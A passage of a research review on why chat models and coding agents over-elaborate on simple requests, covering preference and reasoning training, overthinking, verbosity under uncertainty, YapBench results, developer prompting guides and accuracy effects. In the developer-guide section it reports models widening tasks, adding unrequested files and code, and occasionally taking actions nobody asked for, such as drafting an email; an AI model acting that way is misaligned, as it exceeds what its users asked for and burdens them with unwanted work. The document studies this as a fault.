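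To separate the stages of training, they put a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through SFT and then DPO, and tested it at ten points in each stage. Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during SFT but fell for all three behaviours during DPO. The change in how often the model asked questions is much less clear, because both differences were within the margin of error. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, and requests for clarification rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human feedback, the three behaviours became 7% less frequent on average after PPO and 12% after DPO.

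The preference data also slightly favor answers without questions. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset that Shaikh and colleagues used for DPO, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures include all questions, even closing offers of more help, so they are only a rough measure of clarifying questions. But reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference in the data into a strong tendency in the model, as it does with answer length.

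Newer models differ so much in how often they ask for missing information that preference training alone cannot determine the rate. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two pieces of information from agent tasks and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On a set of software repair tasks, GPT-5.2 used the tool in 81% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Huang and colleagues found that the rate also varies with the harness. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of underspecified runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

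When a prompt is vague, a model can recover much of the lost performance by asking questions. With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all of 100 tool-use tasks at least once in three attempts. It completed 47% when information was missing, and 78% when information was missing but it could ask questions. The drop to 47% is larger than a vague prompt would usually cause, because Pu and colleagues filled half of the set with versions that agents had failed in every trial. The rise from 47% to 78% is more informative, because the chance to ask was the only difference between those two conditions.

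Asking helps much less when the agent has no sign that anything is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated what the success rate would have been if every agent that asked a question had received the complete instructions. It would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because the agents seldom asked about rules that the instructions did not mention.

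## The view that reasoning training and uncertainty produce the extra text

Reasoning training and uncertainty could also lengthen answers, even if every judge preferred short ones. Developers now train many models to work through hard problems step by step before answering, and the models may do the same on easy questions. A model may also write more when it is uncertain of the answer.

### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

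A reasoning model first writes out its working, which chat products often hide or fold away, and then writes the answer for the user. Researchers call it overthinking when the working continues past the point where it helps the answer. Overthinking uses time and computing power, but the user may never see the extra text. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia can write a thousand words of working before it replies "Canberra".

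In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) measured the two parts separately. They gave simple problems to 14 models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which lets users switch thinking on or off. The table gives average word counts for the largest Qwen3 model on school maths problems and date arithmetic. The last group of date problems is hard even for adults.

| Problems | Words, thinking off | Hidden words, thinking on | Visible words, thinking on | Accuracy, off and on |
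|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade maths | 47 | 256 | 64 | 97.4%, 100% |
| GSM8K (harder school maths) | 118 | 890 | 132 | 74.8%, 91.5% |
| Dates, easiest level | 71 | 162 | 99 | 95.9%, 99.4% |
| Dates, hardest level | 324 | 3,079 | 257 | 8.7%, 45.4% |

On the first-grade problems, turning thinking on made the whole output about seven times as long, but the visible answer grew by only 17 words. On the hardest date problems, the visible answer got shorter, probably because the model had already done its working in the thinking. Reasoning training therefore looks like a good explanation for wasted computation but a poor one for extra text in the visible answer, such as a paragraph about Sydney and Melbourne. The comparison is imperfect because the same training may also have changed how the model writes with thinking switched off.

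The output also did not grow by a larger factor on the easiest problems than on GSM8K, where it grew about ninefold. But accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on GSM8K and by less than three on first-grade maths.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide the hidden reasoning of four models into smaller thoughts, each with its own answer, and label how each thought related to earlier ones. In one common pattern, the model found the right answer early and went on trying alternatives. In another, it worked steadily towards a single answer. The researchers blame most of the extra text on repeated checking and needless exploration.

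### Why rewarding correct answers lengthens reasoning

Reasoning training usually relies on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, calculates the credit for each attempt as its reward minus the group's average reward. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. Some versions also rescale these numbers.

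Every token in an attempt receives the same credit, so if a model reaches the right answer in its third sentence and spends ten more checking it, the training rewards all thirteen. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, observed this in a small Qwen3 base model that they trained only on correctness and format. For each attempt, they located the first sentence at which a program could extract the correct answer. As training continued, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that sentence.

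Near the start of training, successful attempts repeated their answers slightly more often than failed attempts at the same problem, so rewarding success also rewarded repetition. This training used no judges, but preference training amplifies judges' bias towards long answers in much the same way.

A reward for correctness alone also favors another step of reasoning whenever that step would raise the chance of a correct answer, even slightly. If the reward includes a small penalty for each step, the model should stop once the penalty exceeds the expected gain from the next step, which happens almost at once on an easy question. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Much Thinking is Enough* that when the reward ignores length, no finite average length of reasoning is optimal. This can hold only where more reasoning keeps helping, and in practice developers also cap the length of attempts.

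The same researchers measured how much of their reasoning four models needed to solve maths problems. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it off after each step in turn, and made the model answer immediately. Depending on the model and the problem set, the model could still answer correctly without 61% to 93% of the steps. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was typically enough, so the model could perhaps have answered many of these problems with no reasoning at all. GPT-4o mini, given the same partial reasoning, could do without only 31% to 60% of the steps.

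The best evidence that reasoning training causes the extra length comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*. They trained Qwen3 base models on 40,000 maths problems, rewarding only correctness and using no preference data. On SVAMP, a set of easy arithmetic word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 239 tokens per answer to 812. On commonsense questions it went from 252 to 571, even though it had trained only on maths.

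Accuracy rose too, from 82% to 93% on SVAMP and from 75% to 80% on the commonsense questions. To test whether these gains required the extra tokens, the researchers trained another copy with a reward that took length into account. The reward favored shorter correct attempts on problems the model solved more than three quarters of the time, and longer ones on problems it solved less than a quarter of the time. This copy was just as accurate on both sets but used only 203 and 139 tokens, so most of the added length had been unnecessary.

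These counts cover the whole output, so they don't show how much of the increase a user would have seen. The effect also depends on the base model. The 14-billion-parameter model became wordier too, but the 4-billion-parameter one dropped from 2,805 tokens to 803 on SVAMP, probably because its base version tended to repeat itself.

### What makes a model think longer

*To Think or Not to Think*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, sums up earlier research as finding that models overthink easy questions and underthink hard ones. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) built *OptimalThinkingBench* to test for both faults.

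The overthinking half has 1,327 general questions from 72 fields and 133 easy maths problems. One question is how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. A Llama 4 model wrote the general questions and their answers, and the researchers kept only the questions it then answered correctly in all eight attempts. The underthinking half has 550 puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 competition maths problems. The researchers chose kinds of task on which a small model with thinking beat a much larger one without it, so the benefit of thinking in this half is partly a result of how they chose the tasks.

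On the easy half, a correct answer after n thinking tokens earns 1 − n/1,000 points. A wrong answer, or one that takes more than 1,000 thinking tokens, earns nothing. The score for this half is the average over all questions. On the hard half, the score is accuracy. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either is low.

| Qwen3-8B | Easy half, accuracy | Thinking tokens | Easy half, score | Hard half, score | Overall |
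|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7 | 24.3 |
| Thinking off | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 |

The two modes get nearly the same overall score for opposite reasons. Of the 33 models tested, OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 71.1, and used an average of 235 thinking tokens on the easy half. The score ignores the length of the visible answer, so a model that writes ten paragraphs about the steel rod without thinking first loses no points.

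The researchers also added irrelevant options to the multiple-choice questions, for a total of 4 to 12 options per question. Each extra option added about 42 thinking tokens on average across five Qwen3 models. A small increase would be reasonable, since a model has to read an option before rejecting it, but 42 tokens is a lot for an irrelevant one.

Models also did much more thinking on questions with numeric answers than on other questions, although many of these asked for simple facts. In four of the five Qwen3 models, thinking produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy on these numeric questions. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that heavy training on maths leads models to treat numbers as a sign of difficulty. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites related evidence that the length of reasoning often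 depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than on how much work it needs.

If surface features determine how much a model thinks, reasoning training might also explain why complex prompts get better results. A page of specification may look more like a hard problem than a one-line request for the same program, and so lead to more thinking and a better result. A preference for length does not predict this improvement. But vague prompts can also lead to long reasoning. According to the survey, models given a question with a missing premise often identify the gap early, then repeatedly guess at what the user meant.

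Models sometimes reach a correct answer, keep reasoning, and end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking and distinguish it from verbose overthinking, which leaves a correct answer unchanged. They made models answer after each step of their reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a Qwen3 model ended with the right answer 55.8% of the time, but would have scored 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

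No model could achieve that gain in practice, because stopping at the first correct answer requires knowing which answer is correct. A model that switches between options will also sometimes reach the right one by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%). But a rule that a model could use, stopping once its answer had stayed the same for two steps, lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. Most of the tests used hard questions about images, so they provide little evidence about simple requests.

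### When the working appears in the answer

If a chat model learns long reasoning without a separate place to put it, the reasoning can end up in the visible answer. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes adding long worked solutions to the examples used for supervised fine-tuning of the chat version. The more the researchers added, the better the model did on science and maths tests. But it also began to reflect excessively, talk to itself and backtrack in its replies, which they considered unnatural for a general chat model.

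This is the most direct evidence that reasoning training can lengthen what users read. The extra length came from imitation, before any preference training. The report does not give the size of the effect, and its one printed example is a competition maths problem, where some working is appropriate. The experiment does not show whether the model would also have included its reasoning when answering a simple question, such as the name of a capital city.

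Preference training may have little direct influence on hidden reasoning. When the Mistral team applied it to the reasoning versions, they removed this reasoning before the reward model scored the answers. A reward model that gives long answers higher scores could then reward only the length of the visible part.

### Writing more when unsure

A person who doesn't know the answer may talk around the question, and language models seem to do something similar. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) called this "verbosity compensation" in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* and defined it as giving a response that could be shorter without losing meaning, even though the prompt asked for a concise one.

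To measure it, they chose questions whose correct answers had at most three tokens and told 14 models to answer in a single phrase if possible. Any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose. Four of the five question sets required finding facts in long texts, and the fifth used general exam questions. On average, 13.6% of Llama 3 70B's responses and 29.4% of GPT-4o's were verbose, and GPT-4o's rate peaked at 50.4% on questions about books and films. The models are now old, and the threshold is so strict that "Pistacia has more species", a wrong answer of four words, counted as verbose.

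The researchers sorted verbose responses that were at least partly wrong into five types: vague answers, repetition of the question, lists of several possible answers, unnecessary detail and unnecessary formatting. For example, when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, but the right answer was bunny costumes.

Verbose responses contained on average 12 percentage points less of the correct answer than concise ones, even though the measure favours long responses, which have more room to include the right words. Longer responses also came with more uncertainty in the four models that the researchers tested for it. For the open models, they measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words it writes. For the closed model, they sampled several responses to the same question and measured how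 much these disagreed.

One proposed explanation is that the extra text results from the model's first word. When a model is confident, one informative token is clearly the most likely start of the answer. When it is unsure, the probabilities are spread more evenly, and the model may start with a safe word, such as one from the question. That word can't stand as a complete answer, so the model has to continue. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on inspecting a few examples.

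The correlation could also have other causes. Longer responses may simply look more uncertain. A sentence containing "Canberra" can be worded in many ways, so a model can assign a high probability to the city and still spread its probabilities over the wording. A difficult question might also both make the model uncertain and call for a qualified answer. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by asking the same question with and without the answer in the prompt. If uncertainty causes the extra words, they should disappear when the prompt includes the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang did not run such a test.

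Uncertainty and preference training may also combine to make answers longer. A model that doesn't know the answer could briefly say so, make a short guess, or list every possibility. If judges prefer the list, preference training could teach the model to list possibilities when it is uncertain. A link between uncertainty and length therefore doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to check whether the link becomes stronger after preference training.

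### Instructions, settings and what each cause predicts

The same model can produce more or less text in different products. Developers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and it may ask for thorough or brief answers. They also choose whether thinking is on and how long it may run. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their thinking on easy questions by 23%, while telling them to think step by step increased it by 10%, with little change in accuracy. The researchers added these instructions to the question itself and counted only hidden thinking tokens, so a commercial system prompt's effect on visible answers may be quite different.

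The possible causes make different predictions:

| Cause | Where the excess should be greatest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for length | In visible answers, even to easy and familiar questions | Removing length bias from the reward |
| Reasoning training | In hidden reasoning, especially on questions that look like maths | Switching thinking off, or charging for length on easy problems in training |
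| Uncertainty | On questions the model finds hard, whatever the subject | Stating the answer in the prompt |
| System prompts and settings | In particular products, but not in others that use the same model | Changing the instruction or setting |

Mathematical questions are often hard, so comparing maths with other subjects would not separate the effects of reasoning training from those of uncertainty. The steel rod question is more useful because it contains numbers but almost any model knows the answer. Extra text in the response would therefore suggest that reasoning training is the cause, rather than uncertainty. GSM8K-Zero, a set of school maths questions that already contain their answers, provides a similar test. Extra text in response to an obscure question without numbers, such as who designed a little-known building, would instead suggest that uncertainty is the cause.

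The most informative test of preference training's role is a familiar question with no numbers, such as the capital of Australia, put to a model with thinking switched off and no system prompt. If the reply is long, uncertainty and resemblance to maths can't explain it. Preference training could, but so could supervised fine-tuning on long examples.

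## How much chat models over-elaborate on simple requests

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, tests claim 1 most directly. They gave its 304 prompts to 62 chat models, testing 14 of them both with and without reasoning, for 76 entries in total. In every entry, the typical answer was longer than it needed to be, by anywhere from a few words to several paragraphs.

### How the score works

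An answer's score is the number of characters it has beyond the minimal sufficient answer, not counting formatting symbols, with a minimum of zero. For example, one prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, and the minimal sufficient answer is "0". The reply "0 °C" has four characters, so it scores 3. A longer reply gives the temperature on two scales, specifies the pressure and adds that impurities can shift the freezing point. It has 147 characters, so it scores 146.

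A model's index is the average of its median excess in three categories: vague inputs, one-fact questions and one-line code requests. GPT-5.2's medians were 190, 49.5 and 21 characters, so its index is 260.5/3, or 86.8. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the index, but it also means the index doesn't show that they occurred.

Hidden reasoning doesn't count as excess either. When the prompt was just "1", OLMo 3.1 Think wrote several hundred words of reasoning about what the user might want, then replied "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" That reply has almost no excess, although much of the reasoning behind it was unnecessary.

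A small excess is not necessarily over-elaboration. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." is 29 characters longer than "Canberra", but few people would call it overdone. On one-fact questions, 20 of the 76 entries, including GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had a median excess of about 50 characters or less, enough for a complete sentence and little else. The median across all 76 entries was 127 characters, perhaps one unneeded sentence. Seventeen entries were above 300 characters, which is a paragraph of about 50 words.

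### Differences between models

The table shows a selection of the results, for models available at the end of 2025. All figures are characters of excess.

| Model | Vague inputs | One-fact questions | One-line code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
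| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 164 | 125.5 | 649 | 312.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 205 | 805 | 1,166 | 725.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 568.5 | 585 | 1,535.5 | 896.3 |
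| GLM-4.6 | 1,064 | 410.5 | 1,317.5 | 930.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the least verbose model, belongs to the same series as the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022 as often excessively verbose. OpenAI revised the series after ChatGPT's launch, so the two models may behave differently. Newer models may also have changed what counts as verbose.

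Models from the same developer can differ widely in verbosity. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was the most verbose model in the test and GLM-4.6 the second most, but GLM-4.7 was the fourth least verbose, with an index less than a twentieth of GLM-4.5's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced about a third as much surplus text as Claude Sonnet 4.5. These gaps are far larger than the margins of error, but the gaps between neighbouring ranks often are not. GPT-4, the third least verbose, scored 51.2, plus or minus about 21, so it may not be less verbose than GLM-4.7.

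A model can also be terse on one kind of request and long-winded on another. GPT-4 Turbo typically exceeded the minimal answer by 63 characters on one-fact questions and by 616 on one-line code. Grok 4 showed the reverse pattern, with an excess of 248 characters on facts and 2 on code. GPT-5 had the lowest excess of any model on facts, 8.5 characters, but its excess on vague inputs was 272.5. A uniform tendency to write at length would not produce these patterns. Developers or their training data seem to set the length separately for different kinds of request.

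Code requests drew the most surplus text. The median across the 76 entries was 461 characters for one-line code, compared with 190 for vague inputs and 127 for facts. Asked for the Git command that displays the state of a working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "git status" under a heading, explained what the command shows, invented sample output and listed two variations with shorter output. Some people who ask for a command do want to know what it does. But several models typically returned only the command or something very close to it, so being able to write code does not by itself make a model add an explanation.

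These figures show that missing information can explain only part of the excess length. Models tended to write more when the prompt was vague, and 48 of the 76 entries had a larger excess on vague inputs than on one-fact questions. However, most models also padded their answers to one-fact questions, and the largest excess was on code requests, which leave almost nothing open.

The printed examples show what the models add to their replies. Given only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash mentioned *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and Jackie Robinson's shirt before asking what the user wanted. When the prompt was "1", DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning raised the possibility of asking for clarification but went on to present facts about the number, citing instructions to be helpful. The same model answered "Who discovered penicillin?" in well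 over 300 words. It praised the question, named Alexander Fleming in the second sentence, then covered the mouse experiments, wartime production and the Nobel Prize before ending with a summary.

Excess tokens cost little on any one request. Borisov and colleagues multiplied each model's excess tokens by its price on 31 December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess cost the most, at $2.71 per thousand prompts, or about a quarter of a cent each. GPT-4's was among the ten most expensive despite its short answers, because of its high price per token. The calculation leaves out hidden reasoning.

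### Newer models and reasoning modes

Borisov and colleagues found a weak tendency for newer models to be more verbose, with a correlation of 0.21 across the 57 models for which they had release dates. Release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in verbosity between models. With no real trend, a sample of 57 models would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in nine.

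A straight-line trend describes OpenAI's models poorly, because they became wordier up to GPT-4 Turbo and terser afterwards. The index rose from 22.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 51.2 for GPT-4 and 252.5 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 167.2 for GPT-4o, 100.7 for GPT-5 and 86.8 for GPT-5.2.

Turning reasoning on changed the index by less than 10% in ten of the 14 models tested both ways, including Claude Opus 4.5 (97.0 without reasoning, 99.2 with it) and GPT-5.2 (86.8 and 89.8). This fits the word counts of Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, in which thinking added a lot of hidden text but little to the visible answer. The setting may not have taken effect in some of the ten. Among the other four, reasoning halved the surplus of DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled that of Qwen-Plus.

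### What YapBench leaves out

All of YapBench's prompts are simple, so it cannot show whether models overdo simple requests more than complex ones. A model that adds 300 unneeded characters to a one-fact answer might add 300, 3,000 or none to an answer that needs a page. The researchers plan to add a comparison set of tasks where detail is useful. They tested only finished assistants, not the base or SFT versions of the same models, so the results don't show which training stage added the extra text.

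The score doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so a model that replied "no" to every prompt would have a nearly perfect index. The researchers defend this by saying that almost any assistant can answer such easy questions. That is reasonable for the core of the answer but less so for the additions. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury, then added that Pluto is larger in diameter, a few lines after stating that Mercury's diameter was twice Pluto's. The score also doesn't measure where the answer appears, so a reply can have the same excess whether it gives the fact first or in the fourth paragraph.

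The results might differ in a chat product, because the researchers sent each prompt without a system prompt and products usually add one. OLMo's reasoning about "1" refers to a system prompt anyway, so some providers may have inserted their own. The researchers also curated the prompts instead of sampling real conversations, so the results show how much models write when a short answer would do, but not how often users send such requests or how much they mind the longer answers.

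### Agents that read too much

Unneeded code is harder to ignore than unneeded text, because someone who asks for a one-line fix and also gets a new helper file has to review and maintain the file or remove it. Agents can also do more work than necessary to produce a minimal change.

Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, give the example of a personal website whose home page has two email links with different icons. The user asks an agent to replace the second icon with the first, which takes a change of about two lines. They say a capable agent that has already edited the site many times may still spend several minutes rereading the icon library and the project's structure. The user gets the right edit, but waits longer and pays more for it.

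To measure this kind of waste, they define redundancy as

(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

where the cost is a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read in full. They then built a simulator with 121 editing tasks at three levels of difficulty and worked out the cheapest sufficient sequence of steps for each. The icon task has a minimum cost of 6.0. A policy of reading every file first costs 66.8, so its redundancy is 10.1. Across all the tasks, that policy's redundancy was 22.1 on edits to a single place, 11.0 on edits across several files and 5.4 on changes to a whole project.

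These figures come from a simulator that contains no language model, so they are not strong support for the claim that agents overdo simple requests most. Yin and Feng scripted the policy to read everything, as a deliberately extreme case, and they acknowledge that the pattern is partly arithmetic. A policy that always reads the whole project does about the same amount of work on every task, so its redundancy must be highest on the tasks that require the least. The figures show how wasteful such an agent would be, but they don't show whether any agent behaves that way.

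In a small test on a real Python library of ten files, GPT-4o did each of five tasks three times under each of three prompts. One prompt told it to read everything first, one set up an ordinary loop of reasoning and acting, and one told it to estimate the size of the job before starting.

| Task | Files the change must touch | Files opened, told to read everything | Files opened, ordinary prompt |
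|---|---|---|---|
| Update the version number | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Update the supported specification | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rename a decoder class | 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Rename an encoder class | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Rename the base class for decoders | 3 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

GPT-4o hardly read more than it needed. On the two simplest edits it opened only the necessary file, even when instructed to read everything, and on the harder tasks it over-read only slightly. With the prompt to estimate first, it used 18% fewer tokens than with the thorough prompt, but only 4% fewer than with the ordinary one. On the simplest edits, it used about the same number of tokens with all three prompts.

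So the only part of the study with a real model does not support claim 1. That part was small, with one model from 2024, a small library and three runs per task. Each run also started afresh, while the agent in the icon example had a long history with the project. Newer coding models may read more of the surrounding code. In a 2025 tip sheet for GPT-5, OpenAI described the model as thorough in gathering context by default and advised developers to limit its tool calls. Yin and Feng also count only what the agent reads, so their results do not show whether it adds unrequested features or needless abstraction.

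### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a general guide for developers, states that its own models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. To counter this, the guide suggests an instruction that tells the model, among other things, not to clean up the code around a bug fix or handle errors that cannot occur.

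Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the tersest models in YapBench, where its answers to requests for one-line code were typically only 23 characters longer than needed. A model can therefore be brief when asked for a command and still build too much when editing a project, which limits YapBench's usefulness for measuring over-engineering.

Guides like these contain no measurements and mostly compare a model with its predecessors, so they cannot show how common a fault is. They also concentrate on behaviour that developers may want to correct. Still, a company has little reason to invent faults in its own products, so the guides are decent evidence that the behaviour occurs.

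The same problems recur in later Claude models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, warns that at high effort settings the model can deliberate longer and gather more context than routine work needs. The effort setting controls how much work a model puts into a request. Fable 5 could also tidy code unasked, explain causes at length and write comments that only restate the next line. Occasionally it took actions nobody had requested, such as drafting an email. Most of these warnings concern higher effort, so some of the excess depends on the developer's choice of setting as well as on the model.

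But lowering the effort does not always shorten the answer. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model's replies and documents are often longer than those of earlier Opus models, and lowering the effort reduces its thinking without reliably shortening the visible text. A short instruction to be concise works better. Opus 5 could also widen the scope of a task by adding steps. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic described its responses in longer conversations as "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable".

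Other models in the same family supposedly adapt to the request. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that Opus 4.8 fits the length of its response to the apparent complexity of the task, which usually makes answers to simple lookups shorter. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 similarly. If these descriptions are accurate, heavily trained assistants don't all have to over-elaborate on simple requests. The problem can also return in a later model, since Opus 5 came after Opus 4.8 and was wordier.

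OpenAI's developer interface has a verbosity setting that controls the length of replies. It defaults to medium, but OpenAI advised in its guide to GPT-5.5 that low is often a better starting point for concise replies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the team behind the coding tool Cursor set GPT-5's verbosity to low overall but prompted it to be more detailed in code. Users got brief status messages and more readable code changes. The team also found that instructions to be thorough, written for earlier models, led GPT-5 to make too many tool calls. Some over-elaboration may therefore come from prompts that developers wrote to make older models more thorough.

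Chat models don't always overdo short requests. Anthropic's general guide gives "Create an analytics dashboard" as an example of an ineffective prompt, and recommends asking explicitly for as many relevant features as possible. That advice would make little sense if the model already added every feature it could. But the dashboard request is underspecified, so it is a different kind of simple prompt from a request to fix one bug.

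By late 2026, some of the guidance had begun to warn about models doing too little. Claude Fable 5.1 already formats its answers less than earlier models, and Anthropic cautions that an old instruction to avoid bullet points and bold text can now remove structure the content needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than its predecessors and suggests that developers reconsider any existing instructions to be brief. When a user's intent is unclear, Astra may propose a next step and wait, so the guide includes prompts that tell it to keep working.

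The same OpenAI guide still has sample instructions against needless helper functions and new tests that aren't required, and against filler badges and redundant headings on web pages. OpenAI says these examples address behaviour it has seen in the GPT-6.2 models. Hidden reasoning also remains hard to suppress in Claude Fable 5.2, which thinks before almost every reply at high effort. In Anthropic's tests, telling the model to answer directly did not stop the reasoning at medium effort or above, and the company recommends lowering the effort instead.

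## Whether elaboration makes answers to easy questions less accurate

Claim 2 is that elaboration makes answers worse. In its most serious version, a model gets an easy question wrong because it writes too much. This can happen only if the extra text comes before the answer, since each token a model writes can depend only on the tokens before it. Working written before the answer can make it better or worse. If a model asked for Australia's capital writes "Canberra" and then a paragraph about Sydney and Melbourne, the paragraph can't change the answer, though it can contain errors of its own.

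In two experiments, researchers found large losses of accuracy, which they attributed to elaboration. In one, they used questions that contain their own answers. In the other, they asked large models to be brief on problems the models often got wrong.

### Questions that contain their own answers

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, built a set of maths questions that need no calculation. They took word problems from GSM8K and removed the last sentence, which asks for an unknown quantity. They then picked a number from the remaining text and had ChatGPT write a question with that number as its answer. In one example, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8, and the question is how many slices a large pizza has. They discarded any question for which GPT-4's answer differed from the intended one, which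 left 2,978 of 3,500. They called this set GSM8K-Zero.

None of the questions should need a calculation, so the researchers could detect over-elaboration by searching the answers for mathematical operators. They tested seven models from 2023 and gave them no instructions on how to answer.

| Model | Answers with calculation | Accuracy without calculation | Accuracy with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
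| GPT-4 | 11.7% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude-2 | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| PaLM | 29.2% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 88.3% | 86.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 88.6% | 80.2% | 36.3% |

GPT-4's perfect accuracy is an artefact, since the researchers had removed the questions it got wrong.

The models mostly calculated the quantities that the original problems had left unknown. On the pizza question, Llama-2-70b-chat calculated that Albert could eat 48 slices in a day and never answered the question. Another problem states that John has been writing for 20 years and asks how long he has been writing. Llama-2-13b-chat did muddled arithmetic about his income and concluded that he had been writing for ten years.

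PaLM was about equally accurate with and without calculation. It often answered first and then added a calculation as an explanation, which came too late to affect the answer.

For the other models, the difference in accuracy does not prove that calculating caused the errors. A confusing question could make a model both calculate and answer wrongly. Chiang and Lee also checked 250 of the questions by hand and estimated that 14.8% of the set was invalid, for example because the question was ambiguous or did need a calculation. About 30% of the questions that ChatGPT got wrong were invalid, compared with 11% of those it got right.

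Invalid questions could explain much or all of the difference for some models, although Chiang and Lee argue that they cannot. In the worst case, every invalid question led to a calculation and a wrong answer. Removing those questions would then raise the accuracy of Llama-2-70b-chat's answers with calculations from 46% to 57%, still far below its 88% without calculation. ChatGPT's would rise from 61% to 89%, much closer to its 97% without calculation. Claude-2 calculated and got the answer wrong on about 11% of all questions, so invalid questions could account for all of those errors.

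A second test gives better evidence because it kept the questions the same and changed the prompt, adding a sentence that allowed the model to skip the reasoning if the question was simple enough. The last column below shows how much accuracy should have risen if calculating caused the whole accuracy difference in the first table. For Claude-2, that difference was 14 points and the share of answers with calculations fell by 34 percentage points, so the expected gain is 0.34 × 14, or 4.8 points.

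| Model | Answers with calculation, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Actual gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1%, 25.7% | 79.7%, 83.6% | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Claude-2 | 74.7%, 40.7% | 88.4%, 88.5% | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 80.3%, 54.4% | 54.5%, 73.3% | 18.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 88.3%, 45.8% | 39.9%, 65.5% | 25.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 88.6%, 32.7% | 41.4%, 68.3% | 26.9 | 24.5 |

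Claude-2 dropped almost half of its calculations without becoming more accurate, so those calculations were probably harmless. The Llama models' accuracy improved even more than expected. The added sentence told them to just give the answer, which may also have helped by drawing their attention back to the question. Needless calculation therefore seems to have noticeably reduced accuracy in the weaker models but had little effect on the better ones. All of these models are old, and a current model might calculate just as often without making the mistakes.

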